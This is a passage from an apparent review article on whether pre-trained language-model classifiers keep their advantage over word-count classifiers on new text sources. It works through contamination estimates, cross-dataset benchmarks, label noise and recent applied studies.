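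Fine-tuning may also remove some contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the MATH training set, which is separate from the test set. Prediction loss on the test set fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set and rose for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were apparently losing the solutions they had memorised. This may be one reason memorisation in BERT didn't always lead to exploitation.

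### How much of the lead on SST-2 could be contamination

These experiments make it possible to put a rough limit on the inflation in one of the largest gaps between the two kinds of classifier. RoBERTa scored 93.2 on SST-2 and the linear SVM 78.9, a lead of 14.3 points. Suppose that RoBERTa's corpus contained 11% of the test sentences, as C4 did, and that RoBERTa classified every one of them correctly. If u is its score on the remaining 89%, then

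0.11 × 100 + 0.89 × u = 93.2

and u is 92.4. Leaving out the seen sentences lowers the score by only 0.8 points.

This calculation assumes that the seen sentences are as hard as the others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, show why that matters. In simulations with the *Hubble* models, dropping the seen items recovered the clean score when the planting was random. When the planted items were harder than average, dropping them left an easier test and a score that was still too high. A full correction has to replace the result on each seen item with an estimate of what the model would have done without exposure:

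corrected score = average of [p × r + (1 − p) × y]

Here p is the probability that the model saw the item in training, r is the probability that it would have answered correctly without having seen it, and y is 1 if its actual answer was correct and 0 if not. For SST-2, with 11% of the sentences seen, the corrected score is 0.11 × r + 0.89 × 92.4, with r as a percentage. The table gives the corrected score for four values of r.

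| RoBERTa's score on the seen 11% without exposure | Corrected score | Inflation | Lead over the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.4, the same as on the rest | 92.4 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| 82.0, as for RoBERTa without pre-training | 91.2 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| 50, guessing | 87.7 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| 0, every answer wrong | 82.2 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The last row is very unrealistic for real film reviews, but even there RoBERTa would still be ahead. The first row probably overstates the effect of contamination, because it is calculated as if exposure to a test example guaranteed a correct answer, whereas unlabelled test text made almost no difference in Dubey's experiments.

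The inputs are approximate. The calculation treats the macro-F1 scores of 93.2 and 78.9 as accuracy, which makes little difference with two classes of similar size. The 11% refers to the official test set and C4, whereas Cunha and colleagues tested on different parts of their data in turn, and RoBERTa was pre-trained on a different corpus.

Reworded copies are the largest unknown. Even defining one is hard in this task, since thousands of reviews say that the acting is good and the plot is thin. But a very large number of copies would have to have helped RoBERTa to explain its whole lead over the SVM. If RoBERTa were no better than the SVM on unfamiliar sentences, it could reach 93.2 only if its training text contained copies of about 68% of the test set and it classified all of those sentences correctly.

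## Benchmarks built to test new sources of text

Contamination probably explains little of RoBERTa's lead on SST-2, but the lead could still shrink on reviews from another website. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training models on one source and testing them, without further training, on another. Four of their seven datasets cover sentiment: SST-2, IMDb, Yelp restaurant reviews divided by cuisine, and Amazon reviews divided by product. The other three cover similarity of meaning, reading comprehension, and whether one sentence follows from another.

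They compared a traditional classifier, a bag-of-words model that uses word counts, with pre-trained transformers and with networks built on word2vec or GloVe vectors. Some of these networks average the vectors. Others pass them to an LSTM, which processes words one at a time, or to a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words.

### Film reviews in both directions

The table gives percentage accuracy for models trained on the short sentences of SST-2 or the full-length reviews of IMDb.

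| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | Transfer drop | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 | Transfer drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| GloVe, averaged | 80.3 | 74.5 | 5.8 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 6.1 |
| GloVe, convolutional network | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
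| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 |

BERT Base leads the bag-of-words model by 11.3 points on SST-2 and by 13.6 when both are tested on IMDb instead, so its lead becomes 1.2 times as large. In the other direction, from IMDb to SST-2, the lead grows from 5.9 points to 9.3, or 1.6 times as large. RoBERTa's lead becomes 1.3 times as large in the first direction and 1.5 times as large in the second.

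These shares partly reflect how hard each test set is, a problem that comparing results on the same test set avoids. On IMDb's reviews, BERT Base leads by 5.9 points when both models train on IMDb and by 13.6 when both train on SST-2. On SST-2's sentences, its lead falls from 11.3 points when both train on SST-2 to 9.3 when both train on IMDb. Averaged over the two test sets, BERT's lead grows by about a third, from 8.6 points with training labels from the same source to 11.5 with labels from the other one.

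The bag-of-words model is also a fairly weak baseline. It scored 85.9% on IMDb, while the linear support vector machine in González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán's study scored 89.9%. A stronger traditional classifier would reduce BERT's lead on the original source, and perhaps on the new one too.

### Restaurants, products and sentence pairs

The Yelp test is much milder, since reviews of Chinese and Italian restaurants have a lot in common. Averaged over all twelve moves between American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, the bag-of-words model lost 2.5 points, while BERT Base, RoBERTa and a convolutional network on word2vec vectors each lost a little under one point. BERT Base's average lead over the bag-of-words model rose from 5.9 points to 7.5. Results for individual moves are too noisy to interpret. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500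 reviews, where chance can shift a score by a point or two.

For Amazon reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues report results only for BERT Base. It transferred well between closely related products, such as men's and women's clothing, but poorly from baby clothing to music. Without a bag-of-words result, readers can't tell whether BERT's lead over bag-of-words models shrank. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested only transformers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. After training on telephone conversations, BERT Base scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech.

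The largest drops occur on the task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, where the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. When the test text changed from image captions to video captions, a GloVe LSTM fell from 79.8 to 43.1, while RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. However, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 between two kinds of news text. The bag-of-words model fell from 39.7 on the image captions to 4.4 on the video captions. Because it did poorly even on the image captions, its drop has little bearing on ordinary text classification, where word counts work well.

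An older reading comprehension system trained on Daily Mail articles answered more CNN questions correctly (36.9%) than Daily Mail questions (30.8%), probably because the CNN questions are easier.

### Recognising text that doesn't belong

A film-review classifier given a post about motorcycles will still label it "positive" or "negative". Ideally, it would report low confidence so that a person can check. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and gave them text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They set a confidence threshold that let through only 5% of the unrelated texts, then measured what percentage of film reviews it rejected. A model that assigned confidence at random would reject 95%.

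Averaged over the five datasets, the bag-of-words model rejected 88% of the genuine reviews, the GloVe LSTM 85%, BERT Base 33%, BERT Large 31% and RoBERTa 43%. The bag-of-words model was usually more confident on newsgroup posts than on film reviews. Length may be one reason, since the word weights in a long post can add up to a total far from zero even if no single word is informative.

A benchmark's accuracy score doesn't reflect this advantage of pre-trained classifiers. The advantage is still modest in practice, because a user who wants to catch 95% of the stray texts with BERT Base also has to check a third of the ordinary reviews by hand.

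### What the GloVe and RoBERTa comparisons can explain

Corpus size alone can't explain why BERT transfers well, since GloVe's corpus was about 280 times as large as BERT's. Averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.6 points above the bag-of-words model when transferred to IMDb and 0.8 points below it when transferred to SST-2. BERT Base beat the averaged GloVe vectors by 13.0 and 10.1 points in the same two tests.

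Size could still matter for BERT, because GloVe and BERT give the classifier different things. GloVe supplies only static vectors, so the classifier has to learn from the labelled reviews how to combine words. BERT supplies twelve layers that already combine words in context. The LSTM could use word order, but it learned how from one dataset's labels, and it lost 11.4 points when moved from IMDb to SST-2. The benchmark included no randomly initialized transformer, so it can't separate the benefit of pre-trained layers from that of the architecture.

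Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that more varied text improves transfer, because RoBERTa did better than BERT Large. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa led by 2.0 points on SST-2 and by 4.5 on IMDb. But RoBERTa also pre-trained for longer and without BERT's task of predicting whether two passages are adjacent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, longer training improved accuracy more than extra text did. Testing their intermediate versions on IMDb would help separate the effects of text and training time, but Hendrycks and colleagues used only the finished model. The larger corpus also did not help on every test, since RoBERTa was worse than BERT Large at detecting unrelated text at the 95% threshold.

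The language models may also have seen text from the new sources during pre-training. IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the site that supplied SST-2's sentences all publish their reviews online, so RoBERTa's web text could include some of them, which would help it on both the old source and the new one. BERT's corpus of books and Wikipedia should contain few such reviews, yet BERT kept its whole lead on average. BERT is therefore better evidence that a lead can carry over without exposure to the test text. RoBERTa's extra gain could come from reviews in its corpus. Dubey found that unlabelled test text gave almost no benefit beyond that of similar text, so general familiarity with reviews is a likelier reason for the gain than leaked test examples.

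### Wrong labels are a different problem

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten of the same kinds of models on SST-2 and IMDb, randomly reversing the labels of some training reviews but leaving the evaluation labels correct. The table shows the effect of reversing 30% of the training labels, based on the highest accuracies they report.

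| Model | Correct labels | 30% reversed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.6 | 64.7 | 20.9 |
| word2vec, summed | 80.8 | 80.5 | 0.2 |
| word2vec, LSTM | 86.3 | 82.9 | 3.3 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 | 11.0 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.9 | 88.7 | 6.2 |

The robustness measure divides the change in the percentage of reversed labels by the change in accuracy. A classifier whose accuracy barely changes therefore scores high, even if that accuracy is low. When reversed labels increase from 0% to 30%, summed word2vec vectors score about 130 and RoBERTa scores 4.8, although RoBERTa is still eight points more accurate at 30%.

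The comparison also depends on which models count as traditional. Mishra and colleagues group the bag-of-words model with networks that combine word2vec or GloVe vectors, and say the group is more robust than transformers. But the bag-of-words model lost more accuracy than any transformer in the table. The models that summed word vectors did well, and they used vectors pre-trained on unlabelled text.

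The paper's other set of figures, which compares groups of models, is less favourable to transformers. RoBERTa falls from 94.3 to 69.8 and BERT Large from 92.7 to 72.5, both well below the LSTM's 82.9. The bag-of-words model falls to 62.4. So the paper shows that large pre-trained models can lose a lot of accuracy when labels are wrong, but not that word counts are a safer choice.

The two studies are compatible because they change different parts of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the training labels correct and change the source of the text to be classified, while Mishra and colleagues keep the source the same and introduce errors into the training labels. A network with over 100 million adjustable parameters can fit many wrong labels, and knowledge of English doesn't reveal which labels are wrong. Someone with carefully checked reviews from one website needs the kind of evidence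 Hendrycks and colleagues provide, while someone with cheap, error-prone labels needs both kinds.

### Which failures pre-training can repair

Even correct labels can teach a misleading rule. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pre-training helps a classifier deal with inputs unlike its labelled examples but doesn't correct biases in those examples. They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Training starts from weights w₀, and each step changes them in proportion to

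Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

where x is a training input, y is its label (1 or −1), and the sum runs over all training examples. Every step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training can't move the weights in a direction that no training input has. In the directions it can reach, it arrives at the same best weights from any starting point, provided that the loss has a minimum and the steps are small enough. The final weights are therefore

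w = w* + (the part of w₀ at right angles to every training input)

with w* fixed by the labelled data alone.

Suppose that the table of word counts has a column for "appalling", but no labelled review uses the word, so training never changes its weight. If the weight starts at zero, the word has no effect on a new review, but if pre-training has somehow set it to −2, the word correctly counts against the film. Now suppose that "sequel" appears in many labelled reviews, nearly all negative. Training determines the weight for "sequel" whatever its starting value, so pre-training can't stop the classifier from marking down a good sequel reviewed on a fan website.

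Fine-tuning a transformer is more complicated because it changes the features as well as the weights on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They plotted accuracy on the original images against accuracy on altered ones for models without pre-training, then measured how far above that trend pre-trained models scored. This corrects for the pre-trained models' higher accuracy on the original images. Pre-trained models scored well above the trend when the altered images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down, but barely above it when a tint had matched the label in training and no longer did in the altered images.

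Better labelled data can fix some problems that pre-training can't. To train a model to recognise blond hair in photographs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in hair colour. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire original dataset, in which few men were blond.

The film-review results fit this account. SST-2's short sentences presumably cover fewer words and constructions than IMDb's long reviews, so more of IMDb's language is unfamiliar to a model trained on SST-2 than the reverse. BERT's lead on IMDb's test reviews more than doubled when the training labels came from SST-2 instead of IMDb. Training on IMDb's labelled reviews leaves fewer gaps for pre-training to fill, and BERT's lead on SST-2's sentences shrank slightly when the labels came from IMDb. Two moves between datasets can't establish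 a rule, and language models may have some defence against bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier arguments, from work on text, that pre-trained models can learn from a few counterexamples, such as a handful of positive reviews of sequels.

### Larger and harder benchmarks

Later benchmarks include many more sources, but mostly compare pre-trained models with one another. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 outside datasets. The models' scores fell by 20% on average. The best model's score (ELECTRA-large) fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while the score of people who had seen only a few examples from the original tasks fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

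Sentiment classifiers transferred better than that average. Models trained on SST-2 scored between 82.5% and 94.7% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart. BERT Base scored 89.4%, and several larger models beat the human score of 92.4%. Models did worst at judging whether sentences are grammatical, where ELECTRA-large scored 37.9 on a correlation scale that runs to 100.

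In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider such tests too easy. For their benchmark, BOSS, they chose sources that differ from the training data and cause large drops in performance. For sentiment, they trained Google's T5-large on Amazon reviews labelled positive, negative or neutral. They measured similarity between datasets by averaging the vectors of each dataset's texts and comparing the averages, with identical datasets scoring 100.

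| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Has neutral texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | Yes | 90.9 |
| DSC, product reviews | 86.0 | No | 95.6 |
| DynaSent, sentences chosen to fool models | 57.3 | Yes | 47.4 |
| Yelp | 49.2 | Yes | 89.3 |
| IMDb | 36.7 | No | 92.7 |
| SST, film-review sentences | 33.7 | Yes | 75.2 |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.7 | Yes | 49.9 |

Yuan and colleagues criticise pairing SST with IMDb because the two are so alike, with a similarity of 84.6, yet T5-large scored 17.5 points higher on IMDb than on SST. This may be partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews, so the classifier never had to separate mild praise from indifference, a boundary that annotators draw in different places. Similarity is also a poor guide to scores across the table, since DynaSent, where scores are low, is closer to Amazon than Yelp is. The low scores on tweets and DynaSent are real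 failures, but these sources were chosen partly for their difficulty, so the scores don't estimate the drop an ordinary user should expect.

BOSS also compares fine-tuned models with prompted ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026, scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews with no examples in its prompt, below T5-large. But it scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on the tweets, over 18 points above T5-large on each. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews evidently made T5-large rely on some patterns that worked only on those reviews. Yuan and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 Turbo's training corpus may have included these public datasets.

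*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects distribution shifts that arise in practice, in text and other data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes two of its text tasks. In one, a classifier trains on about a million Amazon reviews by 5,008 customers and predicts star ratings for 1,334 other customers. The score is the accuracy at the tenth percentile of customers, so it reflects how the classifier does on the customers it handles badly. The other task reports accuracy on toxic comments for whichever of several demographic groups has the lowest accuracy. A traditional classifier could be close to BERT in average accuracy but far behind on these measures, or the reverse.

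Good results on one new source don't guarantee good results on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on seven outside datasets during training. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. When a model did better on one outside dataset than expected from its score on the original, it sometimes also did better than expected on the others and sometimes did worse, and the pattern varied from model to model. Each model had at most 128 labelled examples, so larger training sets might give steadier results.

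Two studies from 2026 include TF-IDF in the comparison again. In *Baszta* (2026), which concerns harmful Polish text, a pre-trained classifier's macro-F1 lead over logistic regression shrank from 4.3 points to 3.4 on a new test set. With a score that weights every decision equally, rather than every class, the lead grew from 7.6 points to 13.6. The share of the advantage kept is 0.8 by the first score and 1.8 by the second, so it can depend heavily on the choice of score.

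*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examines repetition within a source. The task is to sort purchases into categories, and many purchase descriptions recur word for word. On descriptions absent from training, copying the label of the most similar known purchase scored 29.2% with TF-IDF and 34.8% with pre-trained sentence vectors. A fine-tuned transformer scored 54.0% on repeated descriptions and 29.6% on new ones. Pre-training helped somewhat with new wording, but a standard test that mixes repeated and new descriptions would overstate every method's accuracy on the new ones.

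### Text written after the corpus

None of these benchmarks guarantees that the new source is absent from the pre-training corpus. Text written after the corpus was collected can't be in it, except for passages that quote older text. If a pre-trained classifier still outperforms traditional ones on this later text, exposure to the test examples during pre-training can't be the reason.

A smaller lead on later text is harder to interpret, because products, slang and opinions also change. The best evidence would be the lead measured each month, with both classifiers trained on the same older labels. Language usually changes gradually, whereas the pre-trained model's exposure to test text stops at the corpus's end date. If the lead stayed near eight points until that date and then dropped to five, contamination would be a likely cause. A slow decline from eight to five over several years would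 suggest language change instead.

The traditional classifier is necessary here because scores can rise or fall over time. Thomas and colleagues found that the scores of two versions of GPT-5.6 fell over the years for predicting scientific citations and rose for answering questions about the news. They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including ones for classifying patents and scientific papers. The previous year's score predicted a given year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. Testing on recent text is therefore a better way to estimate how a classifier will do next year, even if contamination is not a concern.

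Testing on later years is not enough to show how a pre-trained model handles new text if its pre-training corpus covers those years too. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) trained classifiers on Amazon reviews or *New York Times* articles from one period and tested them on later periods. Networks with randomly initialized word vectors deteriorated dramatically, while those built on GloVe, BERT or other pre-trained representations did not necessarily deteriorate. This supports the claim that pre-training helps classifiers handle change over time. Some of the pre-training text came from the same years as the test text, but after further experiments Agarwal and Nenkova consider it unlikely that this overlap explains the result.

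*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) used dataset release dates to study prompted models. It tested 12 language models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. When a dataset was released after a model's training text was collected, and there was no other sign that the model had seen it, the model rarely did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Significant improvements over that baseline were much more common on older datasets. The newer datasets did not seem harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned language models showed no trend with release date.

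This result is a reason for caution about prompted models' benchmark scores, but release dates are an imperfect test because a dataset from 2023 can contain older text. The date mainly rules out exposure to the finished dataset and its labels. Only seven of the datasets date from 2021 or later, and several of those involve unusual tasks, such as judging statements about monetary policy. The models are also several generations old. For fine-tuned classifiers, the result is mildly reassuring, because leaked labels should have raised their accuracy on the older datasets.

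*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter design, comparing language models before and after further pre-training on dated web text, with questions drawn only from pages published after that text. The further training raised macro-F1 for five of six models, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. Because the events in the questions happened after the corpus ended, the models couldn't have recalled the answers from articles about them. The gain was about as large on the study's other questions about recent events, so articles containing the answers are unlikely to explain those results either. However, the study measures the benefit of newer pre-training text, not the advantage of pre-trained models over classifiers based on word counts.

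The equivalent test for text classifiers would take few resources. BERT was released in 2018, and the film and product reviews in Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark come from datasets published by 2016. Researchers could train BERT and a support vector machine on labelled reviews from before 2018, then compare them on reviews written since.

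## Cross-dataset tests in applied fields

Sentiment classifiers transfer between datasets more easily than classifiers for hate speech, false news or exam questions, because a positive review means much the same thing on IMDb as on Yelp. For the harder tasks, a second dataset usually comes from another team, which collected its text elsewhere, wrote its own definition of the category and ended up with different proportions of each class. These differences all occur at once, so a lower score on the second dataset can have several causes, and pre-training can help with only some of them.

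### Early results for false news and hate speech

Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, concluded that traditional models tend to generalise better than pre-trained transformers. Iceland trained six traditional classifiers on TF-IDF counts and fine-tuned six transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on headlines and short statements from five datasets. The best transformer beat the best traditional classifier on every dataset's own test split, by 1.3 to 6.6 points. On datasets the models had not been trained on, even the two transformers that transferred best mostly had F1 scores near 50, while AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees, did better.

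The evidence for this is weak. AdaBoost's decisions depended on at most 50 words, and only 12% to 26% of the headlines in two of the new datasets contained any of them. It gave the rest a default answer, apparently "true". Its F1 scores on those two datasets were at least 74.8. About 75% and 66% of their items are true, so a classifier that always answered "true" would score about 86 and 80 if "true" is the positive class, as the paper implies.

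Iceland also tested the classifiers on fake headlines written by a language model. XGBoost, trained on COVID-19 news, caught 86.7% of them, compared with 56.7% for BERT. But every headline in this test was fake, so a classifier that labeled everything fake would score 100%. XGBoost may have labeled nearly everything fake, since the same model did extremely badly on the other datasets, which contain true news.

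*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) repeats one of Iceland's tests, training on the ISOT collection of news articles and testing on LIAR, a set of short political statements. It reports AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random false item a higher "false" score than a random true one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). Within ISOT, the TF-IDF classifiers and DistilBERT all scored close to 1. On LIAR they all fell to near 0.5, and none was more accurate than labelling every statement real. Comparing how well the two families transferred makes little sense here, because neither had learned anything useful about truth.

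*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed similar failures in hate speech classifiers. Neural networks from before BERT lost about 30 or more points of macro-F1 when researchers tested them on another dataset. Fine-tuned BERT lost between 2 and 30 points, depending on the pair of datasets. Linear SVMs and logistic regression also transferred badly, but the studies used different datasets, so the review can't show whether BERT kept its advantage over them.

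Some of these drops also started from inflated scores. One older system had extracted its features from the training and test text together. Another had duplicated examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same example could appear in both the training and test sets.

Later work on hate speech generally favours pre-trained models but does not measure their advantage over traditional classifiers. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) cites a 2020 finding that BERT variants generalise better than other models. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compared pre-trained models with one another and found that larger ones transferred better.

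### Paired scores from 2026

Five studies from 2026 report scores for both pre-trained and traditional classifiers on the old source and the new one. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, sort statements from French accident reports by their role in the accident. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, sort exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. Arkoh, Feitosa and Assunção (2026), in *Where are the Hidden Gems?*, identify discussions of software design. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, detect machine-written text. The fifth study, *Baszta*, deals with harmful Polish text.

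The table gives scores out of 100, averaged where a study has several new sources. It lists the transfer drop for the traditional classifier first, then for the pre-trained one.

| Task and study | Measure | Traditional, old → new | Pre-trained, old → new | Transfer drops | Lead, old → new | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software design, Arkoh and colleagues | AUROC | 88.1 → 55.0 | 95.8 → 70.8 | 33.1 and 25.0 | 7.7 → 15.8 | 2.1 |
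| Accident reports, Yapi and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 83.9 → 75.0 | 91.9 → 85.8 | 8.9 and 6.1 | 8.0 → 10.8 | 1.4 |
| Harmful Polish text, *Baszta* | Macro-F1 | 86.8 → 46.2 | 91.1 → 49.6 | 40.6 and 41.5 | 4.3 → 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Exam questions, Faraji and colleagues | Weighted F1 | 76.0 → 51.3 | 83.0 → 54.6 | 24.7 and 28.5 | 7.0 → 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Machine-written text, El Attar and colleagues | AUROC | 96.9 → 88.3 | 98.5 → 89.2 | 8.6 and 9.3 | 1.6 → 0.9 | 0.6 |
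| Machine-written text, same classifiers | Macro-F1 | 83.2 → 81.1 | 90.7 → 70.3 | 2.1 and 20.4 | 7.5 → −10.8 | −1.4 |
| False news, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* | AUROC | Near 100 → near 50 | Near 100 → near 50 | About 50 each | About 0 → about 0 | Not meaningful |

Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

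### Accident reports with one set of labels

The accident study is the cleanest of these tests because the labels stayed the same. Two experts applied one set of guidelines to reports from construction, metallurgy, chemicals and plastics, and an industrial-cleaning company. They labelled each statement as describing the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or its consequences, and agreed on 89% to 94% of the statements before settling their differences. A machine in use is part of the work situation unless it is described as defective, which makes it an unfavourable condition.

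Yapi and colleagues trained their classifiers only on construction reports. The fine-tuned model's lead over logistic regression on TF-IDF grew from 8.0 points to 10.6 on both metallurgy and chemicals and plastics, and to 11.2 on the cleaning company's reports. The lead should grow like this if the general-representation argument is right, since the equipment and materials change but the categories don't. Contamination probably doesn't explain this, because the lead was largest on the cleaning company's internal reports, which a public web corpus is unlikely to contain.

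Pre-training alone gave only a small advantage, though. When Yapi and colleagues froze the same network and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors, the classifier beat TF-IDF by 2.4 points on construction and by an average of 1.9 on the new sources. On the company's reports, the frozen network did slightly worse than word counts. Fine-tuning only the last one to three layers gave averages of 80.0 to 82.2 on the new sources, compared with 85.8 for fine-tuning the whole network.

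The 2025 study of implicit hate speech similarly found that freezing a large model lowered performance by less than two points on the original dataset but by up to seven on others. So the frozen model's vectors don't necessarily contain most of what a classifier needs in an easily usable form, and fine-tuning on one dataset can improve transfer to another.

The lead here also depends on the baseline. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest on TF-IDF would have lowered the traditional score from 67.5 to 51.7 and widened the pre-trained models' lead from 24 points to 34.

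### Exam questions and software discussions

Bloom's taxonomy sorts questions into six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. A question's level can depend on the course. For example, "Why did the bridge collapse?" tests memory if the teacher explained the collapse in class and analysis if not. Faraji and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. One was BERT, and the other was an SVM using TF-IDF features that gave extra weight to verbs. Since each dataset was used equally often for training and testing, differences in difficulty between datasets should largely cancel out.

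On datasets it wasn't trained on, BERT kept less than half of its seven-point lead over the SVM, but one very small training dataset accounts for most of the loss. That dataset has 126 questions, of which about 100 were available for training. After training on it, BERT averaged 37.5 on the other datasets and the SVM averaged 49.5. Without the four tests that used it for training, BERT keeps about 90% of its lead, which falls from 8.0 points to 7.1 on other datasets. BERT evidently needs more than 100 labelled questions to transfer well.

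Both classifiers still lost about 25 points or more. Faraji and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the labels, but their GPT-5 results suggest that this is only part of the reason. Without labelled examples, GPT-5 scored between 71 and 76 on all five datasets. If the teams had labelled by very different standards, one reading of the taxonomy could hardly have fitted all five that well. Much of BERT's drop to 54.6 probably comes from learning the wording of one question bank. However, GPT-5 may have seen some of these public datasets with their labels, which would weaken this inference.

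Local conventions seem to matter somewhat. Giving GPT-5 chosen examples and typical verbs from each dataset raised its average from 74.4 to 81.2. Some of that gain may come from scoring GPT-5 on the example questions themselves, which Faraji and colleagues don't mention excluding. BERT's best transfer score, 76, was also between two datasets that share an author, who may have carried over conventions or even questions.

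In the software study, the definitions clearly differ between the training text and the new sources. The training text comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users tag their questions by topic. Answers and comments inherit the question's tag even if they have nothing to do with design. Human annotators labeled the new sources. One team looked for discussion of a program's structure, another for speculative language or supporting reasons, and a third for admitted flaws such as misplaced code and temporary solutions.

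Arkoh and colleagues report an AUROC of 87.2 for their best transformer on the first of these datasets, but only 64.5 and 60.7 on the other two. The best scores for traditional classifiers, taken from an earlier study, are 63.2, 51.3 and 50.5. The transformers' lead therefore grew on all three datasets, although the table's averages use the best model for each dataset, chosen after the results were known.

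The earlier study also replaced words in the new text with similar words from the training text. On the dataset about program structure, this raised the linear SVM's score from 63.2 to 79.8, so unfamiliar vocabulary was evidently a large part of the SVM's problem. A similar replacement lowered the best transformer's score from 87.2 to 79.5, which suggests that pre-training had already taught it how the words were related. The transformer's original score is 7.4 points above the improved SVM's, almost the same lead as on Stack Overflow.

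### How changed labels shrink a lead

Even a classifier that understands the new text perfectly will lose points if the new dataset uses a different definition. Suppose there are two classes, and a fraction m of the new texts would have the opposite label under the old guidelines. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on the new texts as judged by the old guidelines. If the changed labels are unrelated to its mistakes, then

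measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m = m + (1 − 2m)a

The same formula applies to both classifiers, so subtracting one from the other gives

measured lead = (1 − 2m) × lead under the old guidelines

With m = 0.2, a pre-trained classifier's score falls from 92 under the old guidelines to 75.2 under the new labels, and a traditional classifier's score falls from 84 to 70.4. The pre-trained classifier's lead shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.8, although neither classifier has become worse at the task it learned. In real data, the changed labels are probably concentrated in borderline cases, where classifiers also make more mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

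Hate speech datasets give plenty of reason to expect a large m. *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German* (2024) found that only six of its eight outside datasets defined hate speech explicitly. Yin and Zubiaga cite a comparison of word vectors in which "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset was very different from "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" in another.

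*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) evaluates a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic. The classifier caught 94% of the tweets that another dataset labelled abusive, but its training data was poorly suited to detecting tweets labelled sexist or racist, since a sexist remark can be polite.

Labels can shift within a single benchmark too. According to *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), posts containing certain terms are labeled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets of HatEval, a collection of tweets. A classifier that learns how often a term signals hate in the training set will misjudge it in the test set.

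### Class balance and thresholds

A classifier can rank new texts well and still label them badly, because labelling also requires a threshold. In *Baszta*, an early version of the pre-trained model gave self-harm texts an average probability of 0.81 on the original source but only 0.27 on the new one. Its AUROC for self-harm on the new source was still 0.94, so it could tell most of these texts apart from the others, but a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many of them.

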